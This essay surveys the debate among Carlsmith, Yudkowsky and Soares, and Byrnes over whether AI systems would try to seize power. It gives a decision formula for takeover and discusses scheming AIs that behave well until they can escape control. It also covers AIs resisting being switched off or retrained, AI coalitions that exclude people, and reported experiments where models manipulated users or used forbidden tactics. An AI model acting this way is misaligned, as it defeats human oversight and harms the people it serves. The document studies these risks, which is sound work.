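Carlsmith lists four aspects of an AI's motives that affect whether it would try to take over. A rough formula, which is not his, shows how they interact. The AI tries if

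$$pA-(1-p)F-I>S.$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *A* is how much the AI would value the power, *F* is how bad failure would be for it, *I* is its aversion to the methods, and *S* is how much it values its best option without rogue behaviour. If *A* is 10, *F* is 15, *I* is 3 and *S* is 2, the AI tries to take power only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent. If success is certain, *F* no longer matters and the AI goes ahead. But if *I* is 9 instead of 3, it does not try even when success is certain.

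Carlsmith objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume takeover would have almost no downside for the AI. They argue that takeover would serve some drive of the AI's and conclude that the AI would take over. That follows if *p* is close to one and *I* is close to zero. For AIs of intermediate ability, Carlsmith thinks developers can keep *p* lower by limiting what the AIs have access to. He cares most about these systems because he hopes they will help make later ones safe.

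Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible AI is a better first target than a sovereign one, but they expect the attempt to fail. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an AI with a slightly wrong motive for refusing to seize power would still refuse when it could get away with it and refusing meant giving up something it wanted. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments for the fragility of value but none for the fragility of corrigibility. Such an argument would have to show that small errors that no test detects would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power, not just odd behaviour.

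Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario about unfamiliar situations plausible but thinks developers might avoid it. They could make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at its new level, and then give it more freedom without changing it again.

Carlsmith acknowledges that refusals might fail in several ways. An AI that won't lie might find a way to take over without lying, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. In the formula, *I* therefore has to be high for every route to power, not just the obvious ones. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant did something similar on a small scale when it stopped inventing bookings and learned to talk users out of booking. An AI can also give a refusal too little weight, as Wei and colleagues' models did when they noted that a tactic was forbidden and then used it. If it gives refusals too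 much weight, it may become too afraid of breaking a rule to be useful.

Those two experiments show that optimisation can lead small models to break a rule when their reward keeps conflicting with it. They don't show that this would happen in a model that developers had consistently trained to refuse, which is closer to what Carlsmith has in mind.

One reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay doubted that we can learn much from good behaviour so far, because an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well until it could escape control. The same reader expected rules about actions to constrain an AI's planning only from the outside, while the planning itself still aimed at results. An order to stop is an obstacle to an AI trained to complete tasks, so this reader would rather aim the planning itself at keeping people in control. Another reader pointed out that even if careful developers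 avoid building an AI with long-term goals of its own, someone else may build one.

The doubt about past behaviour is hard to answer because both explanations predict the same good behaviour while the AI is under control. Carlsmith accepts that scheming of this kind would undermine his evidence. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman AIs with alien motives, even though it might work.

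### Small differences between people

If small errors in values are fatal under strong optimisation, the same should apply to people, whose values also differ. Carlsmith gives the example of two kinds of utilitarians. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. Both would cure a child's toothache, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

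People also differ in less philosophical ways that could matter. Many want good things mainly for themselves and their families, so two people with equally ordinary motives might want very different worlds. A defender of human values could reply that people would agree if they reflected long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient claim about human psychology that nobody has established.

Carlsmith points out that someone who took extremal Goodhart seriously enough would trust nobody else with the future, and might not even trust themselves after reading a book that slightly changed their values. He doesn't hold this view, and thinks plenty of people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximiser would. But he doubts that we should judge either people or AIs mainly by the universe they would create with unlimited power. People have never had to pass that test, because laws,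 rivals and shared norms prevent any one person from deciding everything.

This makes the safety of human-like values depend partly on the balance of power. Having many AIs wouldn't automatically create a balance that protects people. The AIs might reach agreements among themselves that give people no share, if people have nothing to offer them or threaten them with.

One reader objected that adding powerful beings with different values to the world isn't always bad. The reader argued that population growth does this constantly, and that few people would be better off on an Earth with a tenth as many inhabitants. The reader accepted that things could go badly if AIs were warlike or formed a coalition against people.

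### What people do with power

A 2016 Econlib post replying to Yudkowsky argued that AI not being "automatically nice" was a flimsy reason for worry, since humanity isn't automatically nice either. The post still found it plausible that AIs might be dangerously unpleasant. The same comparison is also a reason to worry about human-like AI, because if people aren't reliably nice, an AI that faithfully copies their motives won't be either.

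People with great power have often used it to enrich themselves, silence critics and stay in office. Many of them had seemed decent while others could still stop them. If an AI assistant is a character drawn from human text, as the persona selection model suggests, it might have similar tendencies that no test of a closely supervised chatbot would reveal. People also generally resist being killed or brainwashed. We sympathise with that, but an AI that felt the same about being switched off or retrained would be harder to correct.

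Steven Byrnes presents this dispute as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The pessimist argues that people are honest partly because they might get caught, so an AI that was certain it wouldn't get caught could stop being honest. An AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it. The optimist replies that people also take pride in their virtues, and mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed sane and humble.

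One ruler is too little evidence, and rulers are a biased sample because people who want power are more likely to get it. A copy of an average person might therefore behave better than history suggests. But every ruler so far has needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers who could withdraw their cooperation, and a superintelligence might not need anyone. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI's motives develop in the right way.

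### Building in social drives

Byrnes considers a hypothetical AI that learns as a brain does, mainly through reinforcement learning. He proposes giving it selected human drives instead of relying on text. He thinks human kindness grows largely out of two innate rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that people we admire think well of us, and over time it produces pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out the drives that make us enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

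Neither sympathy nor approval is a safe reward on its own. An AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables and keep them blissful on heroin. Pride in respecting other people's wishes should prevent that, but an AI that mainly wants approval may lie to get it. Even an AI with both would have to apply them to the right beings. People feel for their families but not for bacteria, and an AI might treat people as we treat bacteria or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

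Byrnes expects the balance between the drives to matter. If sympathy is too strong, it overrides everything else, and if it is too weak, it does nothing. He thinks there must be workable settings in between, but he doesn't know what they are.

### Why nobody knows the right reward

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes explains that the reward is a tiny part of a program but has an enormous effect. If we swap the rewards for winning and losing in a program that learns board games, it becomes excellent at losing. Honesty is harder to score than a game, which has a clear result. In practice, a penalty for lying only penalizes getting caught, as with the inspectors' penalty for misleading sales pitches.

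Human development seems to avoid this problem, at least sometimes. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* describes human social instincts as an apparent proof that rewards can produce something other than a ruthless power-seeker. But neuroscientists haven't established how the brain's innate rewards lead to compassion. Byrnes has a hypothesis but says it needs much more experimental evidence.

Even a correct account of the brain might not be enough. Human drives have always operated in a human body and culture, and a person's childhood lasts many years. Byrnes compared people, who learn to drive in weeks, with self-driving cars, which took billions of dollars to develop. A reader objected that learner drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that engineers designed the roads for them, so their reward function may explain little of the difference. Compassion could similarly depend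 on upbringing.

How much this matters for language models depends on whether they stay human-like as developers train them with more reinforcement learning. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone invents new methods, despite the counterevidence from people and language models. A commenter suggested that an optimist could expect systems built on imitating people to keep human-like goals even as they become superintelligent.

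Byrnes currently favours trying to make his brain-like AI honest by rewarding it for resolving its own confusion. He hopes it would come to take pride in understanding things and telling people the truth, as he thinks happened to him. He prefers this to rewarding it with people's approval, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. The AI would then advise people on how to protect themselves from dangerous superintelligence. Byrnes says that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse. He worries, among other things, that people would ignore the AI's advice even if it was good.
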